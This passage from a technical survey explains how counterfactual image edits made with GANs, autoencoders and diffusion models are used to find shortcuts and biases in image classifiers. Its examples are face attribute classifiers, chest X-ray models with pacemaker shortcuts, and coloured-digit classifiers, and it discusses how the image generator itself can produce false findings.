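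When editing one attribute also changes others, some of those changes are legitimate if the question is about the attribute's whole effect. Denton and colleagues consider it appropriate that their age edits often change hair colour, but they warn against inferring a causal relationship, since the generator has learned only which features occur together. Dash and colleagues' method, ImageCFGen, uses a causal diagram that they assume. When the user changes an attribute, the method updates everything downstream of it in the diagram and then generates the image.

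For hair colour, pale skin and bangs, Dash and colleagues assumed that no attribute affects another. They made seven edits to 10,000 test photographs, leaving out any edit that would add an attribute the face already had. The classifier under test labels faces as attractive (1) or not (0), and they define

bias = P(0 → 1) − P(1 → 0),

the share of images whose label the edit raises minus the share whose label it lowers. The score was 0.158 for black hair with pale skin, 0.164 for brown hair with pale skin and 0.073 for blond hair with pale skin. The paper's text describes the flips for blond hair with pale skin as going mostly the other way, but the positive score fits only the numbers in its table.

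None of these edits changed the skin alone, so the effect of pale skin has to be estimated by comparison. Changing the hair to black, brown or blond without changing the skin gave scores of 0.018, 0.041 and −0.02. Subtracting these from the scores for the edits that included pale skin suggests that pale skin raised the share of faces labelled attractive by about 9 to 14 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the excluded faces differed between edits.

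A classifier can respond to a change and still have a bias score near zero. As a comparison, Dash and colleagues also made the photographs brighter, which flipped 19.2% of the labels, more than any other edit. About half the flips went each way, so the bias score was −0.001. Opposite changes can also cancel in Goyal's effect for a two-class problem and in Denton's average score change. An average of absolute changes would avoid this, but it would not show which label the attribute makes more likely.

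Dash and colleagues used a more complicated diagram for age. They assumed that age affects grey hair, a receding hairline and eyeglasses, and used the CelebA labels to estimate how common each is among younger and older people. Making young faces older gave a score of −0.136, and making older faces younger gave 0.087. Both scores include the classifier's response to hair and glasses, so they don't show whether it would react to wrinkles alone.

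The choice of causal diagram can change the measured effect considerably. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) returned to a classifier for attractiveness and assumed that makeup can make a nose look pointier and eyebrows look more arched. Makeup had a larger effect on the classifier when the edit included these consequences than when it changed makeup alone. The estimate from changing makeup alone was below the lowest value allowed by any causal model consistent with the data and the diagram, so it understates how much wearing makeup changes someone's score. However, it is the relevant estimate for measuring how much the classifier relies on makeup itself.

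### Attributes named in words

All these face edits depend on attributes that somebody had labelled in thousands of photographs. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the user type the attribute instead. Its system, ZOOM, uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. To find an edit for glasses, ZOOM subtracts CLIP's numbers for "a face" from those for "a face with eyeglasses". It then finds which of the many separately adjustable style settings in a StyleGAN, a type of GAN, produce a matching change in the image.

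For each image, ZOOM searches within a limit for the edit strength that moves the classifier's output furthest from its original value. Other terms in the search preserve the image's overall structure and the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. The sensitivity score is the average absolute change in the classifier's output at that strength. A person chooses the attribute to edit, but the size of the edit depends partly on the classifier, so the score is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical change.

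To test ZOOM, Luo and colleagues planted a bias in CelebA. They trained an age classifier on 10,000 images of young people with bangs, 10,000 of older people without them, and only 100 of each of the other two combinations. ZOOM ranked bangs as the attribute with the largest effect. It also ranked the planted attribute first in other tests, such as one involving lipstick. This is a useful success on real faces, but the bias was very strong, and the planted attribute was on the list the researchers gave ZOOM.

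Luo and colleagues repeated the bangs test with AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled attributes. Bangs again scored highest, but the remaining attributes scored lower than they had with ZOOM. Luo and colleagues think AttGAN separates attributes better, which would mean that some of ZOOM's smaller scores come from entanglement. When they checked 1,000 images, each edit had mostly changed the intended attribute. But they used CLIP both to guide the edits and to check them, so a confusion inside CLIP could affect both. They presume that CLIP is free of bias and list this assumption among the method's limitations.

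High sensitivity is not always a fault. Using ZOOM, Luo and colleagues found that a cat-and-dog classifier responded strongly to green eyes and vertical pupils, which are reasonable signs of a cat. They also found that an eyeglasses classifier responded to bushy eyebrows, which is more suspicious. They suggest that the classifier links eyebrows with eyeglasses because they are in the same part of the face.

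Text-guided editing has since moved from GANs to diffusion models. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) edits faces with a text-to-image diffusion model and scores each attribute by the average difference between the classifier's outputs for edited and unedited images.

The strength of the edit also matters when it isn't chosen by a search. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) compares the causal concept effect to a drug trial with only two doses. If the higher dose is so extreme that it cancels the benefit, the trial shows little or no effect, although a moderate dose would have worked. The paper's method therefore changes a property of an image in small steps and measures the classifier's response along the way.

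### Adding and removing a suspected shortcut

In medicine, the suspected attribute is often an object. People with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker, so a classifier for enlarged hearts could learn to rely on pacemakers. To test for this, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, remove the pacemaker from the image or add one, and run the classifier on the edited image. Comparing accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers is not enough, because the two groups differ in other ways.

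The FastDiME method adds noise to the X-ray and then removes it step by step with a diffusion model. At each step, a separate classifier trained to recognise pacemakers steers the image towards having or lacking one. The classifier under test is not used for the editing. After about half the steps, the method compares the partly restored image with the original and restricts further changes to the places where they differ most. FastDiME is faster than earlier methods of this kind, reducing the running time on 1,000 face images from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

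Weng and colleagues checked the measurement by adding biases of different strengths to the training data. For each of four tasks, they made three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% (balanced) of the images with the target label also had the suspected shortcut. The first three columns of numbers below give the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence when the shortcut was flipped. The last two give the average signed change for the most biased classifier.

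| Task and suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% | Shortcut removed | Shortcut added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.36 | +0.27 |

In every task, the change was larger for classifiers trained on more biased data. Separate tests confirmed that the most biased classifiers had learned the shortcuts. The one for enlarged hearts scored 0.98 on test images with the same bias as its training data and 0.58 on balanced images, where guessing would score 0.5.

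The absolute change was not zero for classifiers trained on balanced data, so the 0.36 for pacemakers should be compared with a baseline of 0.12. Part of that baseline probably comes from the editing. With balanced training on the smile task, the classifier's confidence fell by 0.09 when FastDiME removed a smile and by 0.04 when it added one. If the classifier used smiling as a cue, its confidence should move in opposite directions for the two edits. A user testing a single finished classifier has no balanced version to compare it with and so would not know the baseline.

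The rows are hard to compare because some shortcuts are harder to edit than others. Weng and colleagues measured how far each edit moved the confidence of the classifier that recognises the shortcut. The average was 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for chest drains. The low measured reliance on drains, especially the change of only −0.04 when a drain was removed, may be partly because the drains were still visible after editing.

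The method also depends on the classifier that guides the editing. If that classifier learned to recognise pacemakers partly from enlarged hearts, the edit might shrink the heart as well as remove the device. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the guiding classifiers for the medical datasets only on patients with the disease. They argue that it is easier to train an unbiased detector for a shortcut than for a disease, because shortcuts are usually easy to recognise.

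Removing a device can also reveal that a classifier uses disease to detect devices. *PRISM* (2025) edited medical devices out of chest X-rays with a text-guided diffusion model and found that a classifier trained to detect devices still reported them. The paper's explanation is that devices often occurred with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), so the classifier probably used the effusion as a sign of the device. Traces of the device left in the edited image could produce the same result.

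In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested four existing models that each detect several conditions in chest X-rays. They took scans with no abnormal findings and used a text-guided diffusion model to make six copies of each, adding a different condition to each copy. In all four models, adding one condition also changed the predictions for the others. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised the other predictions of one model, Ark+, by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat signs of any illness as evidence for other illnesses.

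Two radiologists examined 800 of the edited scans, and their findings make some of these changes in prediction ambiguous. For the six conditions that Cooke and colleagues kept, the requested condition was present in 89–99% of the images. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the images made for most other conditions, and in 92% of those made for fluid in the lungs, where doctors would often expect one. A model that predicts an enlarged heart after such an edit may therefore be correct. The rise in other predictions, such as hernia, is better evidence of a shortcut, though it doesn't show whether the model was responding to the requested condition or to the enlarged heart.

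More recent editing methods are designed to prevent such side effects. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) notes that an edit can follow its instruction and still alter another finding or move a medical device. Its method uses one mask to limit where the diffusion process can change the image, then a second to blend the result into the original scan.

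A different approach is to accept that editing has side effects and subtract them. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) does this for vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It defines reliance on a cue as

*R* = P(wrong answer after a misleading edit) − P(wrong answer after a control edit).

The test measures reliance on the surroundings by erasing an object, such as a computer mouse, while leaving the keyboard and desk in place. The model then has to say whether the picture contains a mouse. In the control, it sees the same edited picture but has to say whether it contains an unrelated object that is also absent. If damage from the erasing makes the model more likely to say yes to any question, both error rates rise, and subtracting the control rate removes the effect. On two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object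 did, so the main result is hard to dismiss as a side effect of editing, at least for those models.

### Attributes that nobody listed

An attribute edit can test only an attribute that someone has thought of, and the methods differ in how many attributes they can test. Goyal's autoencoder needs a concept label for each training image, and the CelebA studies could choose from 40 attributes. Text-guided editing can test any attribute that a user can describe and the generator can draw, but Luo and colleagues name the need for a user who knows the subject as a limitation of their method.

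The choice of attributes affects how robust a classifier looks. When Luo and colleagues let ZOOM combine five attributes, including bangs, blond hair and pale skin, it changed an age classifier's answer for 62% of the images. Adding beards, smiles and lipstick raised this to 91%. Part of the increase comes from having more ways to alter each face, but a tester who stopped at five attributes would have thought the classifier much harder to mislead than it was.

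Researchers may also leave an attribute out on purpose. Denton and colleagues declined to edit gender, objecting that CelebA treats it as binary and visible and that the edits would mostly reproduce stereotypes. Dash and colleagues also declined, because they could not draw a causal diagram for gender that was free of social bias. These are good reasons, but the smile classifier missed 11.2% of smiles on faces labelled male and 5.0% on other faces, and no edit tested gender as a whole. The edits to makeup and stubble may explain some of the difference.

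Other shortcuts are missing because nobody would guess them. Someone testing the classifier for freight and passenger cars would probably list the colour of the cars, the weather and the landscape before thinking of a view down a railway track.

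## Letting the classifier steer the change

A classifier-guided edit can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. For example, if an edit meant to change the classifier's answer to "passenger car" keeps the freight car but removes the receding railway track, it shows that the classifier was using the track as a shortcut. The hard part is getting the search to return a change that a person can see and name.

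### Searching the pixels directly

The simplest search works on the pixels themselves. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

*L*(*x*′) = *λ* · *L*_pred( *f*(*x*′), *y*′ ) + *D*(*x*′, *x*),

where *x* is the original image, *x*′ the edited one, *f* the classifier and *y*′ the answer the user asked for. *L*_pred is large when the classifier gives *y*′ a low probability, *D* measures how far the edited image is from the original, and *λ* sets how much the first term counts against the second. The gradient of *L* gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that lowers the total. The program shifts all the pixels slightly in those directions, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

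This search tends to end in an adversarial example. A classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values shows why. If every value shifts by *η* in the helpful direction, the score rises by *η* times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.004 (about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels), the score rises by about 6. That raises a probability of 5% to about 96%, with no visible change to the image. Real networks have the same weakness, although their scores are not weighted sums of the pixel values.

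Repainting a red three green, by contrast, makes large changes to a few pixels, which *D* penalises heavily. A search for the smallest change may therefore return noise even when the classifier relies almost entirely on colour.

One remedy is to use an adversarially robust classifier, which developers train on such altered images until faint noise no longer changes its answers. A pixel search on a robust classifier produces visible, meaningful changes. But Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, note that robust classifiers are less accurate, so few people use them. An auditor also can't replace the classifier under audit with a robust one, because the results would describe the replacement.

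### Searching through a generator

The usual remedy is to search among latent codes instead of pixels. The program adds a change *ε* to the image's code *z*, decodes the result and passes the new image to the classifier. It then uses the gradient to adjust *ε*. A decoder that has learned to generate faces from a short code, for example, can't easily produce an arbitrary pattern of faint noise.

Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, built a method of this kind called DiVE. Its generator is a variational autoencoder trained, without attribute labels, to give each number in the code a separate meaning. DiVE looks for several changes *ε*₁, …, *ε*ₙ to the same image at once, and minimises

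*L* = Σ *L*_CF(*ε*ᵢ) + *λ* Σ *L*_prox(*ε*ᵢ) + *α* *L*_div(*ε*₁, …, *ε*ₙ).

The prediction term is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output for the decoded image *x̃* and the requested answer *ỹ*:

*L*_CF = −[ *ỹ* log *f*(*x̃*) + (1 − *ỹ*) log(1 − *f*(*x̃*)) ].

If the request is "smiling" (*ỹ* = 1), the loss is 3.0 when the classifier gives smiling a probability of 5% and 0.05 when it gives 95%.

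The proximity term is *L*_prox = ‖*x* − *x̃*‖₁ + *γ*‖*ε*‖₁. The first part sums the absolute changes to the pixels and keeps the picture recognisable. The second sums the absolute changes to the code. Penalising this sum tends to push many entries of *ε* to zero, so the edit changes few of the code's numbers and, if each number controls a different attribute, few attributes.

The diversity term stops the *n* changes from all being the same:

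*L*_div = √( Σ cos²(*ε*ᵢ, *ε*ⱼ) ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*.

It is zero when the changes are at right angles in the space of codes. For two changes along the same line it is √2, even if they point in opposite directions, so adding sunglasses and removing them count as the same kind of change.

### Adding a smile to explain a smile classifier

The easiest way to make a smile classifier output "smiling" is to add a smile to the face. Rodríguez and colleagues call this a trivial counterfactual. It is much the same as Delzer and Bender's true counterfactual, and it doesn't show what else the classifier responds to. The diversity term doesn't solve the problem, because several numbers in the code may together describe a smile, so *n* different changes can all produce different smiles.

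Their solution is to measure how strongly each number in the code affects the classifier and to force some of the explanations to leave the most influential numbers alone. The measure is the Fisher information matrix,

*F* = E[ ∇_z ln *p*(*y*|*z*) ∇_z ln *p*(*y*|*z*)ᵀ ],

averaged over images and over the classifier's two possible answers. For a two-class classifier that turns a score *s* into a probability *p*, the diagonal entry for the *k*-th number works out as the average of *p*(1 − *p*)(∂*s*/∂*z*ₖ)². It is large when a small change in that number moves the score a lot, and images about which the classifier is unsure count most.

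DiVE sorts the numbers by this entry, cuts the sorted list into *n* groups, and lets each explanation change only one group. A refined version also uses the off-diagonal entries to put numbers that act together in the same group. If all the numbers that describe a smile end up in one group, the other explanations have to change the classifier's answer without changing the smile.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels faces as young or not. They counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's output but not that of an oracle classifier trained on a much larger set of faces. They compared DiVE with Progressive Exaggeration, which uses a conditional GAN trained on the classifier's own data, and with xGEM+, a simpler search through a variational autoencoder.

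| Method | Non-trivial counterfactuals | Attributes changed per image |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% | 3.7 |
| xGEM+ | 18.6% | 6.9 |
| xGEM+ with DiVE's type of generator | 34.6% | 6.7 |
| DiVE, no Fisher information | 43.5% | 4.8 |
| DiVE, sorted by Fisher information | 43.0% | 4.8 |
| DiVE, grouped by Fisher information | 51.1% | 4.6 |

Fisher information accounts for little of the gap between 5% and 51%. Sorting made no difference here, although it helped in another test on faces. Grouping added about 8 points, and giving xGEM+ a generator with better-separated attributes added 16 points by itself.

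An adversarial change also counts as non-trivial, because it alters the classifier's answer but not the oracle's. Some of the 51% may therefore not show a shortcut. Those that do still change four or five attributes on average, and someone has to work out which ones affected the classifier's answer.

### When colour is the strongest cue

DiVE's grouping assumes that the numbers with the most influence on the classifier describe the attribute it is supposed to recognise. That is reasonable for a smile classifier trained on ordinary photographs, but probably wrong for coloured digits. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks tend to rely more on colour than on shape, so the numbers with the highest Fisher values would be the ones that set the colour.

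Suppose someone runs DiVE on the classifier that labelled a green three as a seven, and excludes the most influential group as trivial. The remaining explanations can change only the strokes, so the digit's shape would appear to be the surprising discovery, and the role of colour would stay hidden.

How serious this is depends on what happens to the top group. Rodríguez and colleagues describe keeping the most influential directions fixed, but their procedure also gives every group its own explanation, and then one of the *n* images would change the colour. A user who looked at all *n* would see it. Their own test with a planted bias doesn't settle the matter. They used black-and-white letters and gave each letter its own set of fonts, so there was no colour for the classifier to rely on. (The test did show that DiVE can work with a generator trained on different letters from the ones the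 classifier reads.)

It is safer to let the search move in any direction and judge afterwards whether a change is trivial. A false counterfactual, in which the classifier's answer changes but the digit is still a three, is worth examining no matter how influential the attribute was.

### A step along the weight vector

For one type of classifier no search is necessary. Suppose the classifier uses an invertible network *φ* to turn the image into a code, and computes its score from that code with a weight vector *w*:

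*s*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*) + *b*.

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. To change the answer, take a step along *w* and run the network backwards:

*x̃* = *φ*⁻¹( *φ*(*x*) + *αw* ).

The new score is *s*(*x*) + *α*‖*w*‖², so the user can choose a target score and solve for *α*. Setting *α* = −2*s*(*x*)/‖*w*‖² gives the opposite answer with the same confidence.

For a two-number code, let *w* = (3, 4), *b* = 0 and *φ*(*x*) = (1, 0.5). The score is 3 + 2 = 5, and ‖*w*‖² is 25, so *α* is −0.4. The new code is (1 − 1.2, 0.5 − 1.6) = (−0.2, −1.1), and its score is −0.6 − 4.4 = −5.

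The classifier and the generator are the same network, so no second model can introduce features of its own. The decoded image has exactly the code that the formula produced, and its score is therefore exactly the calculated one. A step along *w* is the shortest change to the code that moves the score by a given amount. But the formula applies only to classifiers built on an invertible network, and most classifiers an auditor would meet are not. The new code also may not be one that a natural image would have.

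The step also changes every cue the classifier uses at once. If *w* gives weight to both colour and shape, the decoded three will be greener and more like a seven. Bender and colleagues describe the same problem when using a diffusion autoencoder to explain a blond-hair classifier by moving straight across its decision boundary. Hair colour, make-up and apparent gender change together because they were linked in the classifier's training data.

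### Steering a diffusion model

With a diffusion model, a classifier can influence the picture at every denoising step. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to use this for counterfactual images. Their method, DiME, begins by mixing noise into the original image *x*:

*z*_t = √*α*_t · *x* + √(1 − *α*_t) · noise.

The number *α*_t falls towards zero as *t* rises. DiME stops at step 60 of 200, where the noise has erased the detail but not the layout. It then removes the noise again, and at each step draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean

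*μ*(*z*_t) − Σ(*z*_t) ∇*L*

and covariance Σ(*z*_t). Without the second part of the mean, this is ordinary denoising. The loss *L* combines a term for the requested answer with one for resemblance to the original, so subtracting its gradient pushes each step a little towards both.

An ordinary classifier is trained on clean photographs, so its output for a half-noisy image is unreliable. DiME therefore completes the denoising from each *z*_t without any steering, passes the clean result to the classifier and calculates the gradient there. Dividing that gradient by √*α*_t converts it approximately into a gradient for the noisy image. Completing the denoising from step 60, then from step 59 and so on takes 60 × 61/2 = 1,830 denoising steps for one picture. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, DiME starts again with more weight on the requested class, trying at most three weights.

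Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, avoids the repeated denoising by estimating the clean image in a single step. It subtracts the noise that the diffusion model predicts and rescales the result. With an ordinary classifier, however, the steering barely altered the picture, and the changes it did make again looked like an adversarial example, even though the images had passed through a diffusion model.

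*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE, 2023) adds a second, adversarially robust classifier, whose gradients are less noisy. If necessary, DVCE rotates the robust classifier's gradient until it lies within 30° of the gradient of the classifier under test. The cosine of 30° is 0.87, so a small step in the rotated direction still raises the tested classifier's score for the requested class at least 87% as fast as a step along its own gradient would. Within that angle, the robust classifier can influence what appears in the picture. Augustin and colleagues had chosen a diffusion model trained without class labels so that all features of the requested class would come from the classifier under test, and the second classifier partly undoes this.

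ACE, the method of *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), changes an image's pixels with an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model as a filter. As *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains, the filter adds a moderate amount of noise to the changed image and then removes it. The attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the filtered image the requested answer. The filter removes faint, fine-grained patterns, so the attack has to find changes that survive it. A final pass with the diffusion model blends these changes into the original photograph.

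On the website Machine Learning for Science, the group behind DVCE describes a bias found this way. The classifier's training pictures for the class "bee" contained many flowers. When the search steered a photograph towards "bee", the diffusion model generated flowers but no bees, and the classifier still classified the result as a bee.

The group doesn't report how often this happened, but the finding doesn't depend on which model the flowers first came from. The classifier labeled a picture with flowers and no bee as "bee", and anyone with the same classifier can test it further on real photographs of flowers.

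### Faster and more local edits in 2026

DiME can change parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the decision. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the changes to the places where the classifier's gradient is largest. At each denoising step, it builds a mask from the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for smiles, or 10% for age and for pictures other than faces, and widens the mask slightly. Outside the mask, it restores the original image with the matching amount of noise. A second, smaller mask limits changes to the clean image given to the classifier. Like DVCE, MaskDiME estimates the clean image in one step, and it runs more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME.

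*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works at one fixed noise level instead of a sequence of falling ones. It adds noise once, then improves the noisy image up to 15 times, using a network that predicts a clean image directly from a noisy one. It stops as soon as the classifier gives the requested answer a probability of 85%. Once it starts changing part of the image, that part stays editable, so a smile isn't left half-finished when the mask moves. FiRe produced 1,000 edited faces in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. But it needs a separate generator for each dataset, and training the one for celebrity faces took 20.4 hours on four GPUs.

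The table gives results for adding or removing smiles in CelebA. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones, and lower is better.

| Method | FID | FID against other photographs | Attributes changed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME (2022) | 3.17 | 4.89 | 3.72 | 97.2% |
| ACE (2023) | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 | 97.6% |
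| MaskDiME (2026) | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.78 | 100% |
| FiRe (2026) | 0.69 | 3.14 | 1.71 | 100% |

The first column exaggerates the progress. When a method edits only a small part of each photograph, most pixels stay the same, which lowers the measured distance between the edited images and the originals. The second column avoids this by comparing the edited images with a different half of the photographs. MaskDiME's distance is about four-fifths lower than DiME's in the first column, but only about a third lower in the second.

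The number of changed attributes matters more for finding bias, and FiRe's 1.7 is less than half of DiME's 3.7. This leaves a viewer with fewer possible explanations for the classifier's changed answer. The improvement is larger outside faces. When the task was to turn a sorrel horse into a zebra for a classifier with 1,000 classes, DiME changed none of the classifier's answers, DVCE changed 57.8% and MaskDiME changed 99.7%.

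Local edits work well for a smile, which takes up a small part of the face. A shortcut such as overall brightness affects more than a tenth of a picture's pixels, so a method restricted to small areas could miss it or show only part of it. Guo and colleagues also warn that noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place when there are many classes.

### Changed answers that do not transfer

A method that changes nearly all of the classifier's answers may do so partly by adding noise. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) guard against this by training a second network from scratch to imitate the classifier and counting an edit only if both networks switch to the requested answer. The second network learns the same strategy but has different weights, so noise that exploits a quirk of the first should usually fail on it.

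Bender and colleagues applied this count to a classifier for blond hair. Only 19.5% of DiME's edits, 25.0% of ACE's and 8.4% of FastDiME's passed. The comparison did not include MaskDiME or FiRe, and the figures for DiME and ACE each come from a single run. Still, the results suggest that the diffusion model removes much less of the adversarial noise than flip rates of 97% on smiles imply.

Passing the count doesn't prove that an edit is meaningful either, because some adversarial patterns fool many networks at once. A slower search method called SCE passed 96.5% of the time, but Bender and colleagues observed that it often did so by painting masks and textures onto faces.

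### Concepts and dictionaries

Two other methods from 2026 edit concepts rather than pixels. Oueslati and colleagues add a layer to the diffusion model that holds one number for each named attribute, such as smiling or young. The user flips one number, and the model redraws the picture to match. The method uses a classifier's gradient only to mark the region that may change. Compared with a version of DVCE, their method, C-VCE, altered the pixels 31% less on average, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images instead of 3.8%. It changed the classifier's answer slightly less often, 97.9% of the time against 99.8%.

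This is close to an attribute edit again, since the user picks from a list of attributes. It can also fail to produce the images needed to find bias. Someone who wants to know whether a gender classifier relies on beards needs pictures of women with beards, which are very rare in CelebA. When Oueslati and colleagues requested such pictures, C-VCE produced the requested answer in 1.3% of cases and the DVCE version in 74.8%. They regard C-VCE's low rate as faithful to the data, and the beards the DVCE version added did look unnatural.

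Bender and colleagues keep the search open to attributes that nobody has listed. Their method works on the representation that a large pretrained model computes for an image, and uses a dictionary, which is a list of directions in that representation. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one visual concept. In Bender and Morik's earlier version, the step along direction *v* that reverses a linear classifier's score is

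*δ* = −2 (*w* · *z*)/(*w* · *v*) · *v*.

The calculation is the same as for the invertible network, except that the code moves along *v* instead of *w*. In the example with *w* = (3, 4) and *z* = (1, 0.5), changing only the first number means using *v* = (1, 0). The step is −10/3, which gives a new code of (−2.33, 0.5) and again a score of −5. The step is longer, 3.33 instead of 2, but the second number stays the same. If the first number stands for colour and the second for shape, the decoded image shows a change in colour alone that brings the score to −5.

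A step of that length may take the image outside the range of real images. The later version instead moves the image along each direction to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, and uses the formula only to predict whether the classifier's answer will change. It made about 14 edited faces a second, while DiME, ACE and SCE took 30 to 50 seconds to make one.

To find out which directions a classifier uses, the method fits a simple linear copy of it that uses as few directions as possible. It edits the images along each of these directions, decodes those whose answer should change, and runs the real classifier on them. It counts a flip only if the real classifier's answer changes and the edited image, when encoded again, has moved in the intended direction. A person then looks at pairs of images for the directions with the most flips and decides whether each direction is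 part of the task.

Bender and colleagues tested this on a bias they planted by selecting training pictures so that water jets appeared with fireboats and not with lifeboats. The direction for water jets ranked first of the 6,144 in the dictionary. It was predicted to change 444 answers, but the real classifier changed only 109, and 92 of those passed the last check. The checks matter a great deal, since another direction had 309 predicted flips and only 4 that passed.

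For freight and passenger cars, where they had planted nothing, the first direction altered the body of the car, which is what a classifier should use. The view down a receding track came second, with 40 flips, and graffiti third. Other researchers had reported graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars, but not the track view. The track view seems to have little practical effect, since the classifier was wrong about only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars in pictures that had it. The edits also often rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so a viewer can't be sure that the track alone changed the answer.

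### Images on which two classifiers disagree

A search can also compare two classifiers. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, look for an image *x* that maximises

*p*_f(*y*|*x*) − *p*_g(*y*|*x*),

the difference between the probabilities that classifiers *f* and *g* give to the same class *y*. They start from a picture that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion makes for a prompt such as "a photograph of a waffle iron". The search then adjusts the model's starting noise and its internal encoding of the prompt. Because it isn't limited to things that someone can put into words, it can reach failures that no list of prompts would cover.

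One comparison was between a classifier based on CLIP, which chooses the class whose name best matches the image, and an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The search for "waffle iron" produced plain waffles, which the CLIP classifier labelled as waffle irons with near certainty. The search for "wooden spoon" produced spoons on wooden tables, "steel arch bridge" produced a stone bridge, and "space bar" produced the words "space bar" against a background of stars. The CLIP classifier was apparently responding to parts of the class names.

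Augustin and colleagues then looked for real photographs of the same things. On two photographs of waffles, the CLIP classifier gave "waffle iron" a probability of 1.00 both times, while the ImageNet network gave 0.18 and 0.02. The CLIP classifier's error on "space bar" was weaker, with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.40. Unlike most counterfactual studies, this one can rule out the image generator, Stable Diffusion, as the cause of the mistakes, because they also occur on real photographs.

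A shortcut that both classifiers share cancels out of the difference. If both had learned "bee" from pictures full of flowers, adding a flower would raise both probabilities and wouldn't increase the difference. The method therefore works best when the two classifiers learned from different data, as these two did. But a disagreement doesn't show which classifier is wrong. When Augustin and colleagues compared two networks on the class "goblet", the search produced images of empty wine glasses. Both networks mislabelled them, one as goblets and the other as red wine.

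## How the image generator can produce a false finding

A generator trained on the same biased images as the classifier learns the same link between colour and digit. A colour change in a counterfactual image may then come from the generator, even when the classifier ignores colour.

### Two errors with a red three

Suppose every digit 3 in a dataset is red and every digit 8 is green. One classifier uses only shape and another uses only colour. The table shows how they would label four images that a colouring program could make.

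| Classifier | Red 3 | Green 3 | Red 8 | Green 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Colour only | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The classifiers disagree only on the green three and the red eight. The dataset contains neither, so a generator trained on it may be able to draw only red threes and green eights. Both classifiers label those correctly, so such images can't show which classifier relies on colour.

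The image generator can cause a false alarm by making an unbiased classifier look biased. Suppose someone searches for a small change to a red three that makes the shape-only classifier predict "eight". The search adjusts the latent code until the strokes form an eight, but the generator also turns them green, because every eight in its training data was green. A viewer who sees the colour change along with the prediction may conclude that the classifier relies on colour.

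The generator can also cause the opposite error, a missed bias. Suppose someone tests the colour-only classifier by using the generator to make a green copy of a red three. If the generator can't make one, it may return a three that is still red. The classifier still predicts "three", so its measured reliance on colour is zero.

The same request can also cause a false alarm. If the generator turns the three into a green eight, the shape-only classifier will change its answer even though only the colour was supposed to change.

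Parafita and Vitrià described both problems in face editors in 2019. These editors train against a critic network that penalises unrealistic images. Women with moustaches are very rare in celebrity photographs, so the critic penalises pictures of them. When a user asks for a moustache on a woman's face, the editor may fail to add it or may remove features associated with women in the data. AttGAN did make this edit, but its images got worse as the number of attributes increased.

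The risk also depends on how the generator and the classifier are connected. *LeapFactual* (2025) distinguishes methods that search through an already trained generator from methods that train the generator on the classifier's outputs. In the digits example, training on the outputs can make the shape-only classifier appear to use color. Every image it labels "eight" happens to be green, so a generator trained on those labels will learn to make eights green.

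### The entangled latent space

Sauer and Geiger trained a variational autoencoder on digits coloured using the strongest bias setting in Kim and colleagues' recipe. They limited its latent code to two numbers so that they could plot every code on a flat map. Colour and shape changed together along each axis of the map. If the model had separated the two attributes, moving along one axis would have changed only the colour, and moving along the other only the shape. Sauer and Geiger's laboratory, the Autonomous Vision Group, reports that the map had neat clusters of red zeros and yellow eights but no blue zeros.

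A longer code did not solve the problem, and ordinary GANs behave the same way. Both kinds of model learn to imitate the training images, in which the digit already determines the approximate colour, so a separate number for colour would improve the imitation very little.

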